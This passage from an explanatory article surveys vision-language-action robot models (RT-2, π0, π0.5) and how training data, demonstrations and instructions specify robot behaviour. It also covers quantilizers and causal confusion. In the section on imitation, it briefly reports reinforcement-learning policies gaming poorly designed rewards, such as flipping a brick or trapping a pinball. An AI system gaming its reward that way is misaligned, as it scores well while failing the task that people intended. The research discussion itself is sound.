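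- $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At $\tau=0$ the mixture $A^\tau$ is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the operator's chunk.
- $o$ is the observation, here the camera images and joint angles, and $\ell$ is the instruction.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's output, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It gives the direction in which each number in the mixture should change.
- $A-\epsilon$ is the correct direction, straight from the noise to the operator's chunk.
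- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over demonstrations, noise and values of $\tau$.

The paper prints the correct direction as $\epsilon-A$, but this appears to be a sign error, because its procedure for generating actions only works with $A-\epsilon$. That procedure starts from fresh noise at $\tau=0$ and repeats the following update ten times, with $\delta=0.1$:

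$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^\tau+\delta\,v_\theta(A^\tau,o,\ell)$$

The loss is still a squared difference, so the network still learns an average. But it averages only over the demonstrations that could have produced the mixture it sees. In the vase example, let $-1$ stand for steering left and $+1$ for steering right. For a mixture with value $x$, a perfectly trained network would output

$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{m-x}{1-\tau},\qquad m=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

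where $m$ is the average of the two demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to lie behind $x$. At the start, $x$ is pure noise and gives no clue, so $m$ is 0, the same bad average as before. As the noise shrinks, a positive $x$ becomes much more likely to have come from "right", and $m$ approaches 1.

If the noise starts at 0.5, the value first drifts towards the middle and reaches 0.35 after four steps. After seven steps it is back up to 0.53 and $m$ is above 0.99. After ten steps it reaches 1.00, and the gripper passes the vase on the right. If the noise starts at −0.5, the value ends at −1.00 and the gripper passes on the left. The gripper would head for the vase only if the noise started at exactly 0.

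Predicting a whole chunk of actions at once also helps, because a robot that chose a side 50 times a second might keep switching between left and right in front of the vase. By the time π0 predicts its next chunk, the gripper is usually well to one side, and the camera images show this. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) later replaced OpenVLA's action tokens with continuous outputs too.

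### Broad training, then curated training

Physical Intelligence trained π0 in two stages. The first stage used the company's own demonstrations of 68 tasks on seven types of robot, and public datasets made up 9 per cent of the mixture. Some tasks had far more data than others, so the team weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of examples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore counted about seven times as much.

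For the second stage, the team chose skillful, consistent demonstrations of one task. The simplest tasks needed about five hours of data and the hardest needed 100 hours or more. Black and colleagues argue that a robot needs both stages. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they don't show how to recover from one, while the broad data contain plenty of recoveries but also a lot of slow and clumsy work. The team could specify good performance without a reward function by choosing which demonstrations to train the model on last.

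In the company's own tests, π0 had near-perfect scores on folding a flattened T-shirt and on the easier of two table-clearing tasks after the first stage alone. It did much better than a version of OpenVLA the company trained on the same data. OpenVLA had less training, but π0 was still ahead with a similar amount. Each result averages only ten episodes per task.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

The π0 tests did not show whether a robot could work in a home that was not in its training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three real homes, where wheeled two-armed robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each task had ten trials per home, and many of the tasks took two to five minutes.

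Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing household tasks, recorded in about 100 homes. In the first training stage, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots and web data.

π0.5 produces a movement in two steps. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces an action chunk for that subtask. In symbols,

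$$\pi_\theta(a,\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\hat\ell)$$

where $\hat\ell$ is the subtask and $a$ is the action chunk. The movement depends on the original instruction only through the subtask. People supplied the examples for the first step too, by labelling recorded episodes and by directing a robot through tasks with a series of short spoken-style commands.

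For π0.5, the team also went back to action tokens in the first stage of training, because it had found that training is faster with a compressed form of them. It added a flow-matching action expert in the second stage.

Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes, but their scores include partial progress through a task. For the dishes, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four items and one for putting each in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50 per cent.

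The strongest evidence comes from tests in mock homes. The team varied the number of locations in the mobile-robot training data from 3 to 104 while holding the amount of data constant. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well in these unfamiliar homes as a model trained on data from them. Removing the data from other robots made performance much worse.

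Removing web data from training made no significant difference to the overall household scores, but it clearly hurt performance when the robot had to pick out an unfamiliar kind of object, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. As with RT-2, web training mainly helped the model understand what the instruction referred to. The remaining failures were often physical. The robot struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

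### The instruction as a specification

In all these models, the instruction is the only statement of the task the policy receives while it runs. It is an input, like the camera image, rather than a reward to maximise. It changes which actions the policy is likely to produce, based on what people did when given similar instructions in similar scenes.

The policy uses an instruction such as "Put the cup on the saucer" to select among behaviours that people demonstrated. This selection can be flexible. Nobody had demonstrated moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, so RT-2 had to combine a known movement with a new target. But the policy doesn't search for better ways to carry out the instruction. If someone adds "as gently as possible", the robot will be gentler only if its training linked such words to gentle movements. Similarly, Black and colleagues note that π0.5 handles only fairly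 simple instructions because its training data limit their complexity.

A policy can also ignore the instruction and do whatever is most common in a scene. To test for this, the π0.5 team put five objects on a counter and asked for one of them, which they always placed furthest away. A policy that ignored the words would choose correctly at most about 20 per cent of the time. π0.5 followed instructions much more often than π0, and it improved as the team added training locations.

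Besides understanding an instruction, a model must turn it into something the robot can do in the scene in front of it. When GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, chose the subtasks for π0.5, the robot performed worse than with any other method tested, even though GPT-4 had a list of common subtasks to choose from.

### Robot models in late 2026

The approach that began with RT-2 is now widespread. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs, and notes that π0.5, an open model, is widely used. Nvidia released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, in 2025. The Construction Physics article also mentions a demonstration in which Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 learned new tasks from a few examples, but it advises caution about companies' demonstrations.

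The newest model that Physical Intelligence lists by name is π0.7, from April 2026. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own robot data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for the service on 13 October 2026. Generalist AI opened a similar waiting list the same day, and Google has had one for over a year, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Figure has so far talked only about selling its software together with its robots.

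According to Construction Physics, it is unclear whether VLAs will remain the main approach. One alternative is to build policies on video models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. Work on this approach includes *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) and models such as GigaWorld-Policy and AHA-WAM. A world-action model learns to predict both future images and the robot actions that go with them.

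Video is attractive as training data because it shows how things move, which captioned photographs mostly don't, and RT-2 did not learn new motions from its web training. Video contains no robot commands, so policies trained on it also need demonstrations, and predicting images can take a lot of computation. The two approaches can also be combined. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that in π0.7, a small world model generates pictures of intermediate goals for the policy while the robot works.

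## Which specification problems does imitation avoid?

Researchers train most vision-language-action models without a reward function. This avoids several problems that the early grasping and stacking robots had, though each advantage has limits. Engineers still have to specify the task, now largely by choosing the data.

### No score to over-optimise

Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's score through unexpected behaviour, as when DeepMind's robot arm flipped a brick instead of grasping it. Behaviour cloning also optimises a number, the loss, but a trick that no demonstrator used would increase it, because any probability the policy gives to the trick is taken from the demonstrated actions.

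*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared reinforcement learning with imitation in three simulated toy games with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned forwards. The reinforcement-learning policy leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, the policy trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. In all three games, reinforcement learning got a high reward but did badly at the intended task, and policies cloned from recordings of human play did better at it.

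The cloning loss is still only a stand-in for what engineers want. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out in *CUPID* that this loss isn't always a good guide to how well a policy performs when it controls the robot. Engineers therefore still have to compare policies by running them.

### No success sensor and no random exploration

Google's QT-Opt needed a program to judge every practice grasp. Behaviour cloning needs no such program, so it also suits tasks where no cheap sensor can detect the result. People still have to judge success when they choose which demonstrations to keep and when they test the policy, but they can do this by eye.

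Reinforcement learning also has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. This is tolerable with plastic objects in a bin but not with wine glasses or near people. Cloning avoids this risk during training because it uses only recordings. But when the policy first controls a real robot, it may make movements that no operator made, so someone still has to supervise the tests.

### Tasks that people can show but not define

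In one π0 test, the robot had to take crumpled clothes out of a bin, fold each item and stack it. Black and colleagues trained the policy on demonstrations from operators who folded shirts by remote control, so they did not need a formula for a well-folded shirt.

Demonstrations can replace a reward function only if people can do the task by operating the robot. An operator may recognise a neater fold than they can produce with two grippers and no sense of touch, but behaviour cloning gives them no way to specify it. Preference learning handles that case better.

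### Constraints that nobody wrote down

The cup-and-saucer demonstrations included conditions that nobody had listed, such as letting go of the cup. Demonstrations can also convey what to avoid, such as crushing the cup or scratching the table. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that demonstrations help because teachers may forget to mention a possible failure but shouldn't often commit it themselves.

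Carey formalizes this idea by writing the true value of an action $a$ as $U(a)+I(a)$, where $U$ is the reward that the designer wrote and $I$ is everything the designer left out. The demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if the average of $I$ over the demonstrators' actions is at least $-k$, so the omitted part lowers the value of those actions by at most $k$ on average. A perfect copy of the demonstrators has the same average, whatever $I$ is.

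A constraint appears in the data only if it affected what the operators did. If every cup in the demonstrations was empty, the operators could tilt them freely, so the policy can't learn from those demonstrations to hold a full cup level.

### A bound for imperfect copies

Trained policies are never perfect copies, but it is possible to limit how much extra harm an imperfect one can do. Let $P_D(\tau)$ be the probability that the demonstrators produce a particular whole episode $\tau$, and $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the policy does. The total variation distance between them is

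$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_\tau\left|P_\pi(\tau)-P_D(\tau)\right|$$

This is 0 if the two behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same episode. It also equals the largest amount by which the probability of any event, such as the cup breaking, differs between them.

Now take any cost $c(\tau)$ that lies between 0 and some maximum $C$. The policy's average cost exceeds the demonstrators' by

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_D[c]=\sum_\tau\left(P_\pi(\tau)-P_D(\tau)\right)c(\tau)\;\le\;C\sum_{\tau:\,P_\pi>P_D}\left(P_\pi(\tau)-P_D(\tau)\right)=\delta C$$

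The inequality leaves out the episodes that the policy makes less likely and uses the maximum cost for those it makes more likely. The last step holds because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the increases and the decreases each sum to $\delta$.

Suppose operators break an object in 1 per cent of episodes and $\delta$ is 0.05. We count a breakage as 1 and no breakage as 0, so the policy breaks something in at most 1 + 5 = 6 per cent of episodes. The same calculation works for scratched tables or spilled water, even if nobody thought of them before training.

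The bound is much less reassuring for rare accidents. If operators break something once in 10,000 episodes, the policy could still do so in 5.01 per cent of episodes, about 500 times as often. The bound is also proportional to the maximum cost $C$. Five per cent of $C$ is small if the worst outcome is a broken cup, but $C$ may be the value of the house if the robot could start a fire by knocking over a candle.

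### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, a related idea from AI safety research, gives a better guarantee for rare accidents. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of always taking the best one.

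Suppose operators have recorded 1,000 ways of putting a cup on a saucer, and the cup broke in ten of them. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that scores speed picks at random from the fastest 100. At worst, all ten breakages are among those 100, so the risk rises from 1 per cent to at most 10 per cent. In general, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

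$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution of actions. Carey notes that a quantilizer with $q=1$ simply imitates, while one with a very small $q$ picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

With a 1 per cent breakage rate, the quantilizer's limit is 10 per cent, which is worse than the clone's 6 per cent. With a rate of one in 10,000, the quantilizer's limit is 0.1 per cent and the clone's is 5.01 per cent. The quantilizer does better here because it only does things that people sometimes do. A clone with $\delta=0.05$ might spend 5 per cent of its episodes on behaviour that nobody demonstrated, and we can't use the demonstrations to limit how harmful that behaviour can be, so the total-variation bound needs a maximum $C$ and the quantilizer's bound does not.

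MIRI warns that a quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the trusted distribution and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a robot picks from the top half of the actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an Alignment Forum post, extends the method to decisions with many steps. Carey instead ranked whole recordings and cloned the best ones. In the hopping game, cloning the top 1 per cent worked much better than cloning everything, but selection did slightly worse than plain imitation in the other two games. A network trained on selected recordings also copies them imperfectly, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

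### When does the bound apply?

The bound requires the policy to be close to the demonstrators over whole episodes. The training loss measures closeness one step at a time, and small differences add up over an episode, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$.

In practice, $\delta$ is often large. It is at least the gap between the operators' success rate and the policy's. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts at new tasks after fine-tuning. If an operator would have succeeded every time, $\delta$ was at least 0.25, and the limit on breakages in the example rises from 6 to at least 26 per cent. π0.5 succeeded 17 per cent of the time on the real-robot part of the RoboDojo benchmark, which by the same reasoning gives a $\delta$ of at least 0.83. These policies probably don't break things nearly that often, since a failing robot may just miss the object. But the bound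 doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones, so it guarantees little at current success rates.

The robot must also work in the same situations as in training. Agia and colleagues tested a robot arm outside those situations, on the task of tucking a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the operators slid the bin into place, and in the rest they first picked it up and moved it. For the test, the team changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable in a way the robot could not see. The cloned policy always slid the bin and failed every time.

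Even without the change in weight, this policy did not closely copy the operators. They picked up the bin in a third of the demonstrations and the policy never did, so $\delta$ was at least one third.

Even slight differences in lighting or object position can make current models perform much worse, according to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

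### Choosing tasks and writing captions

Without a reward function, a team specifies much of the robot's behaviour by choosing what to record. If operators in the dataset clear tables but never wipe them, the policy may leave the crumbs.

Shi and colleagues found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each, which agrees with the earlier RT-1 result. Recording only tasks close to the intended use may therefore not be best. They also looked separately at variety in tasks, in robots and in the people giving the demonstrations, and they question whether more variety always helps.

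Captions determine which behaviour the policy associates with which words. If an operator rinses each plate before putting it in the rack, and the caption is "put the plate in the rack", the policy learns to rinse the plate when given that instruction. If someone instead splits the recording into clips captioned "rinse the plate" and "put the plate in the rack", a user can ask for either action.

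Black and colleagues labeled π0's training data by whole task and by segments of about two seconds. In tests of clearing a table, setting one and bagging groceries, π0 did significantly better when a person gave it a series of short commands than when it was given only the overall task. The segment labels made that kind of control possible, and somebody had to decide where each segment began and what to call it.

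### Choosing which episodes to keep

Teams also decide which demonstrations to discard. This is harder than removing failures, because a successful demonstration can still make a policy worse. Agia and colleagues developed a method, CUPID, for finding such demonstrations. They first train a policy on all the data, let it control the robot for a number of rollouts, and label each rollout a success or a failure. They then score each demonstration $\xi$ with

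$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(o,a)\in\xi} g\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\tau$ is a rollout, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.
- $g$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in situation $o'$ if training gave slightly more weight to the demonstrated pair $(o,a)$. The team computes this from the gradients of the network, without retraining it.

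A demonstration scores high if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and low if it made the actions in failed ones more likely. The team then drops the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again.

Training on the selected demonstrations raised the success rate for the recycling bin from zero to between 84 and 88 per cent. The method removed many of the sliding demonstrations, so the new policy picked the bin up more often. In another test, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, and the right direction depended on whether a second book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the direction was also correlated with the background colour. The first policy often followed the colour and succeeded 44 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on selected data succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, but the differences are large.

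$R$ is the kind of success score that behaviour cloning was meant to avoid. It no longer trains the policy directly, but it determines which behaviour the policy copies. Each real-robot task has only 25 rollouts to judge, so a person can score them by eye.

The results also show that a demonstration can look good without being useful. On simulated tasks whose demonstrations had quality ratings, another method kept more of the highly rated ones, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. In the recycling bin task, methods that favour consistent demonstrations gave the pick-up episodes lower scores because those episodes varied more, so these methods kept the strategy that failed.

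Starting from a large pretrained model did not solve the problem. π0 also improved when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same selections, which suggests that its broad training had not taught it to ignore weak strategies. Whether discarding data helps depends on the task. In one simulated task, about 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough for the best result, but in another, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse.

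*Quality over Quantity (2026)* similarly selects demonstrations by estimating each one's influence. In a banana-grasping task on a real robot, policies trained on its selections succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best rival selection method. Policies trained on the top half of the demonstrations succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time, far more often than those trained on all of them.

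The quantilizer argument limits how much selecting a subset of episodes can raise the rate of a fault. If 1 per cent of the original episodes include a breakage, at most 2 per cent of the episodes in any half can include one. Selection can make a fault that is already in the data more common, but it can't add a new one.

### What operators are told, and the dispute over clean data

Two teams can record the same task and get different behaviour because they gave their operators different instructions. For the last stage of π0's training, Black and colleagues wanted demonstrations with a "consistent and fluent strategy". Some companies go further and script the sequence of actions, so that the engineers, rather than the operators, decide how the robot should do the task.

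Spirit AI, a robotics company, argues against scripted demonstrations and titled the report on its Spirit v1.5 model *Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models (2026)*. According to its January press release, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026), operators mostly receive a high-level goal and choose how to reach it, so the recordings include mistakes, recoveries and transitions between skills. The company reports that a model trained on unscripted data learned new tasks faster in fine-tuning, and ended with a lower error on held-out data, than one trained on the same amount of scripted data. Spirit v1.5 also ranked first on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that uses real robots.

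This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The company made the comparison itself, and it measured prediction error, which Agia and colleagues warn can be a poor guide to success. Spirit v1.5 may also have placed first on RoboChallenge for reasons other than its unscripted data, and it did badly on RoboDojo. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* lists no successes for it on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks, although it got a quarter of the way through in two thirds of its attempts. It came last of 16 models in the simulated part. RoboDojo doesn't isolate the effect of scripts either, since the models differ in much more than their data.

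The two sides also mean different things by clean data. Spirit AI objects to scripting in the first, broad stage of training, while the CUPID experiments removed unhelpful episodes from small, single-task datasets. Both could be right, and the π0 training recipe already starts with varied data and ends with carefully chosen data. Spirit AI is also relying heavily on volume, with more than 200,000 hours of interaction data and a target of a million by the end of 2026, according to Rocking Robots' *Spirit AI lands 280m to scale robots through dirty data*. A better test of its claim would be to train the same model separately on scripted and unscripted recordings and have an outside group compare how often each version completes its tasks.

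## What does a policy inherit from its demonstrators?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce what operators did, including their pauses, detours and failed grasps. The remote-control equipment also limits what operators can demonstrate. Even when the demonstrations are good, a policy can learn to base an action on the wrong cue or to ignore the instruction.

### Slow and clumsy demonstrations

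Novices operate robots more slowly than experts, make more errors and record less stable demonstrations, according to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how such differences affect the policies trained on the demonstrations. The study is often called robomimic, after its software.

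Six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In the Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. The team trained policies with and without a memory of earlier observations, and gave them the objects' exact positions instead of images. The success rates, in per cent, were:

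| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from experienced operators | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| 200 from experienced and inexperienced operators | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| 300 from all six operators | 86 | 100 | 53 | 78 |

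On the Square task, policies without memory succeeded 59 per cent of the time when trained on experienced operators' data and 22 per cent when trained on inexperienced operators' data. Adding the inexperienced operators' data to the experienced operators' data made policies without memory worse but helped policies with memory. One possible reason is that a policy with memory can use the last few steps to identify which operator's style it is copying and continue in that style.

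Policies copy failures too. In another test, one operator moved the can correctly in 100 demonstrations and threw it outside the bin in 100 others. When trained on all 200, policies without memory succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts and policies with memory in 70 per cent. With 200 good demonstrations, the rates were 95 and 100 per cent.

For *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer team at AgiBot, a robot maker, used the company's own robots to measure how much clumsiness a policy inherits from its demonstrations. The team fine-tuned four versions of π0.5 to move a block with one arm and then the other. Each version learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained pauses and detours.

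Going from 0 to 80 per cent lengthened the wrist's average path by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and by 19.4 cm when the policy controlled the robot. The policy reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance but only about 45 per cent of the extra jerkiness. It also took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3 to finish the task, a slowdown that a test counting only successes would miss.

### What the equipment lets operators show

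Skilled operators also pause and make detours when the equipment hinders them. An operator who steers by video sees where the arm was a moment ago, so they overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and correct. The Maniformer team added delays to a simulated robot and asked operators to reach a 2 cm target. An extra 200 milliseconds raised the average time from about 13 seconds to 26, and an extra 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. A policy trained on such recordings can copy the waiting and correcting even if it runs on a robot with no delay.

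The controls also shape the demonstrations. In one task, operators had to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. When they used hand controllers for the whole body, they had to switch between the base, waist and arms, and their median time was 35.7 seconds. The median fell to 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset steered the base and head and a program positioned the waist. Demonstrations recorded with the first set-up mostly show the robot moving one part at a time, although it can move them all at once.

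A more human-like hand can also make demonstrations worse. In *ImMimic* (2025), operators trying to hammer with either of two human-like robot hands, the Allegro Hand and the Ability Hand, succeeded in at most 30 per cent of attempts because they had to adjust the wrist angle precisely. Both the operators and the trained policies did better with two simpler grippers.

Without force feedback, operators can't feel how hard the robot is pushing. This is a particular problem if the arm follows commands rigidly, because a small error in the commanded path then produces a large force. In Maniformer's door-opening test, an experienced operator using a rigid arm succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts, and the force peaked at 120.5 newtons in a representative attempt. With an arm that yielded on contact, every attempt succeeded and the peak was 34.6 newtons. Maniformer did not train policies on these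 recordings, but a policy that copied the rigid arm's commands would probably push just as hard.

Operators may also see things that the robot's cameras don't. The same team put a block outside the robot's initial view and asked for demonstrations in which the robot picked it up with the nearer arm. The team collected them in three ways and tested each resulting policy 30 times:

- The operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it directly. The policy chose the correct arm 50 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss.
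- The operator saw only the robot's camera view but already knew where the block was. The policy chose correctly 53 per cent of the time.
- The operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm. The policy chose correctly every time.

In the first two cases, nothing in the recorded images explained the choice of arm, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped. Demonstrators take longer when they look first, so a team that keeps only the quickest demonstrations could discard the most useful ones. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) similarly found that people explored more when researchers hid some task information from them, and that policies cloned from their demonstrations generalised better.

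Demonstration data can also contain sensor errors, though these may do less harm than expected. In a test-tube task, the Maniformer team added fixed errors to the recorded joint angles. Policies trained with errors in 75 of 100 episodes succeeded 67 per cent of the time in the part of the task that needed precision, about as often as those trained on clean data (63 per cent). With errors in every episode, success fell to 27 per cent. The team thinks the policies learned to rely more on the cameras than on the joint angles. But when the robot running the policy was itself miscalibrated, all 30 attempts failed.

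### The brake light and the problem with past frames

A policy learns which observations predict the demonstrator's actions, including observations that don't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy trained on recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, so it makes few errors on the recordings but drives poorly. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road instead, and it drives well.

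The mistake is easy to make because the wrong rule can fit the recordings almost perfectly. Suppose the recordings have ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The rule "brake if the light is already on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, which is two errors in 600 frames, or 99.7 per cent accuracy. But when the policy controls the car, the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on, so the policy never brakes.

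In manipulation, *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that might learn to find a cup by looking at the bowl next to it. The robot could then fail to find the cup if someone moves the bowl.

Past camera frames can have the same effect as the brake light. A policy can infer from two frames how the car or arm is moving, and so roughly what the last action was. People's actions usually change little from one frame to the next, so repeating the last action nearly always matches the recordings. A robot that has learned to repeat its last action may pause where an operator paused and never start again.

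De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted unseen human driving better than one that did not. But when the two policies drove, the one that received the path covered only about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. In their own experiment with the video game Pong, showing the previous action on the screen improved the policy's predictions of held-out demonstrations but lowered its score in the game.

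History can also help. Mandlekar and colleagues found that memory raised success from 17 to 71 per cent on a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. But when they gave policies with memory extra inputs about the motion of the gripper and joints, success fell by 49 to 88 per cent in relative terms. They suspected overfitting to information that the tasks did not require. Causal confusion could also explain part of the drop, because an arm's velocity reveals much about its last action.

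In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer policies still copy their last action. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one alone, then compared its errors on the policies' rollouts and on human demonstrations. Older policies, which predict a single action by regression, were more predictable than people, as the copying explanation suggests. Diffusion policies, which turn noise into actions much as π0 does, were less predictable than people but still performed worse when given a longer history.

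Copying the last action therefore can't be the whole explanation. *BPP* (2026) makes the same point, noting that a long history also contains many irrelevant patterns that a policy can pick up. As a remedy, Torne and colleagues propose training the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so that it learns how the two are connected. On average, this tripled the success rate of diffusion policies with a long history.

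Recordings alone generally can't show which observation caused an action. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs. They then searched for the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations, or by running the policy with different subsets and favouring the inputs that led to higher reward. The second method requires a reward function, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

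### When the scene gives away the task

Many robot datasets consist of one task repeated in a fixed scene. If a cabinet appears only in episodes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn to open cabinets without using the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)=H(\ell\mid o)-H(\ell\mid o,a)\le H(\ell\mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a$ is the action. $H(\ell\mid o)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the image, and $H(\ell\mid o,a)$ is the uncertainty left once the action is also known. $I(a;\ell\mid o)$ measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action. If the image is enough to identify the instruction, $H(\ell\mid o)$ is close to zero, so the instruction can hardly help to predict the action.

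*APT* (2026) derives from this that ignoring instructions raises a policy's lowest possible loss by at most $H(\ell\mid o)$. Suppose 99 per cent of the episodes in a kitchen are "put the cup on the saucer" and 1 per cent are "put the cup in the sink". The increase is then at most 0.056 nats, whereas it could be as large as 0.69 if the two instructions were equally common. With the 99-to-1 split, learning the rarer instruction therefore lowers the training loss very little.

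Lian and colleagues also trained policies without any instructions and tested them in simulation, on a benchmark called RoboCasa and on the four parts of another called LIBERO. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
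| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

LIBERO Goal is the only part of LIBERO that pairs the same scene with several tasks. The results show that a policy can do well on the other parts without understanding language. They don't show that policies trained with instructions ignore those instructions, and the 97.4 per cent score on LIBERO Goal suggests that policies do use them when the training data require it.

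Pooled datasets can cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge dataset, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in the RT-1 data. The team attributes this to the distinctive look of each laboratory's recordings, which a policy can link to that laboratory's tasks.

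To model this, the team considered two datasets that have no tasks and no camera viewpoints in common. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the viewpoint, which should have no influence on what the robot does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between them is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each kind of variety contributes 2 bits. $C$ is then 8, and the link falls to a third.

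This formula overstates how effective variety is. Unless the datasets overlap, a viewpoint still reveals which dataset an episode came from, and therefore which tasks are possible, however many viewpoints each dataset has.

Xing and colleagues found that demonstrations with overlapping viewpoints helped on a real robot. They first fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts and often did the task it had learned for that viewpoint. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75 per cent and the policy stopped doing the wrong task.

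More varied training data can even make a policy worse if the variation is tied to the task. In simulation, the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and a small VLA's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. So the benefit of variety in the earlier RT-1 and DROID experiments may not carry over to datasets that always pair the same tasks with the same scenes.

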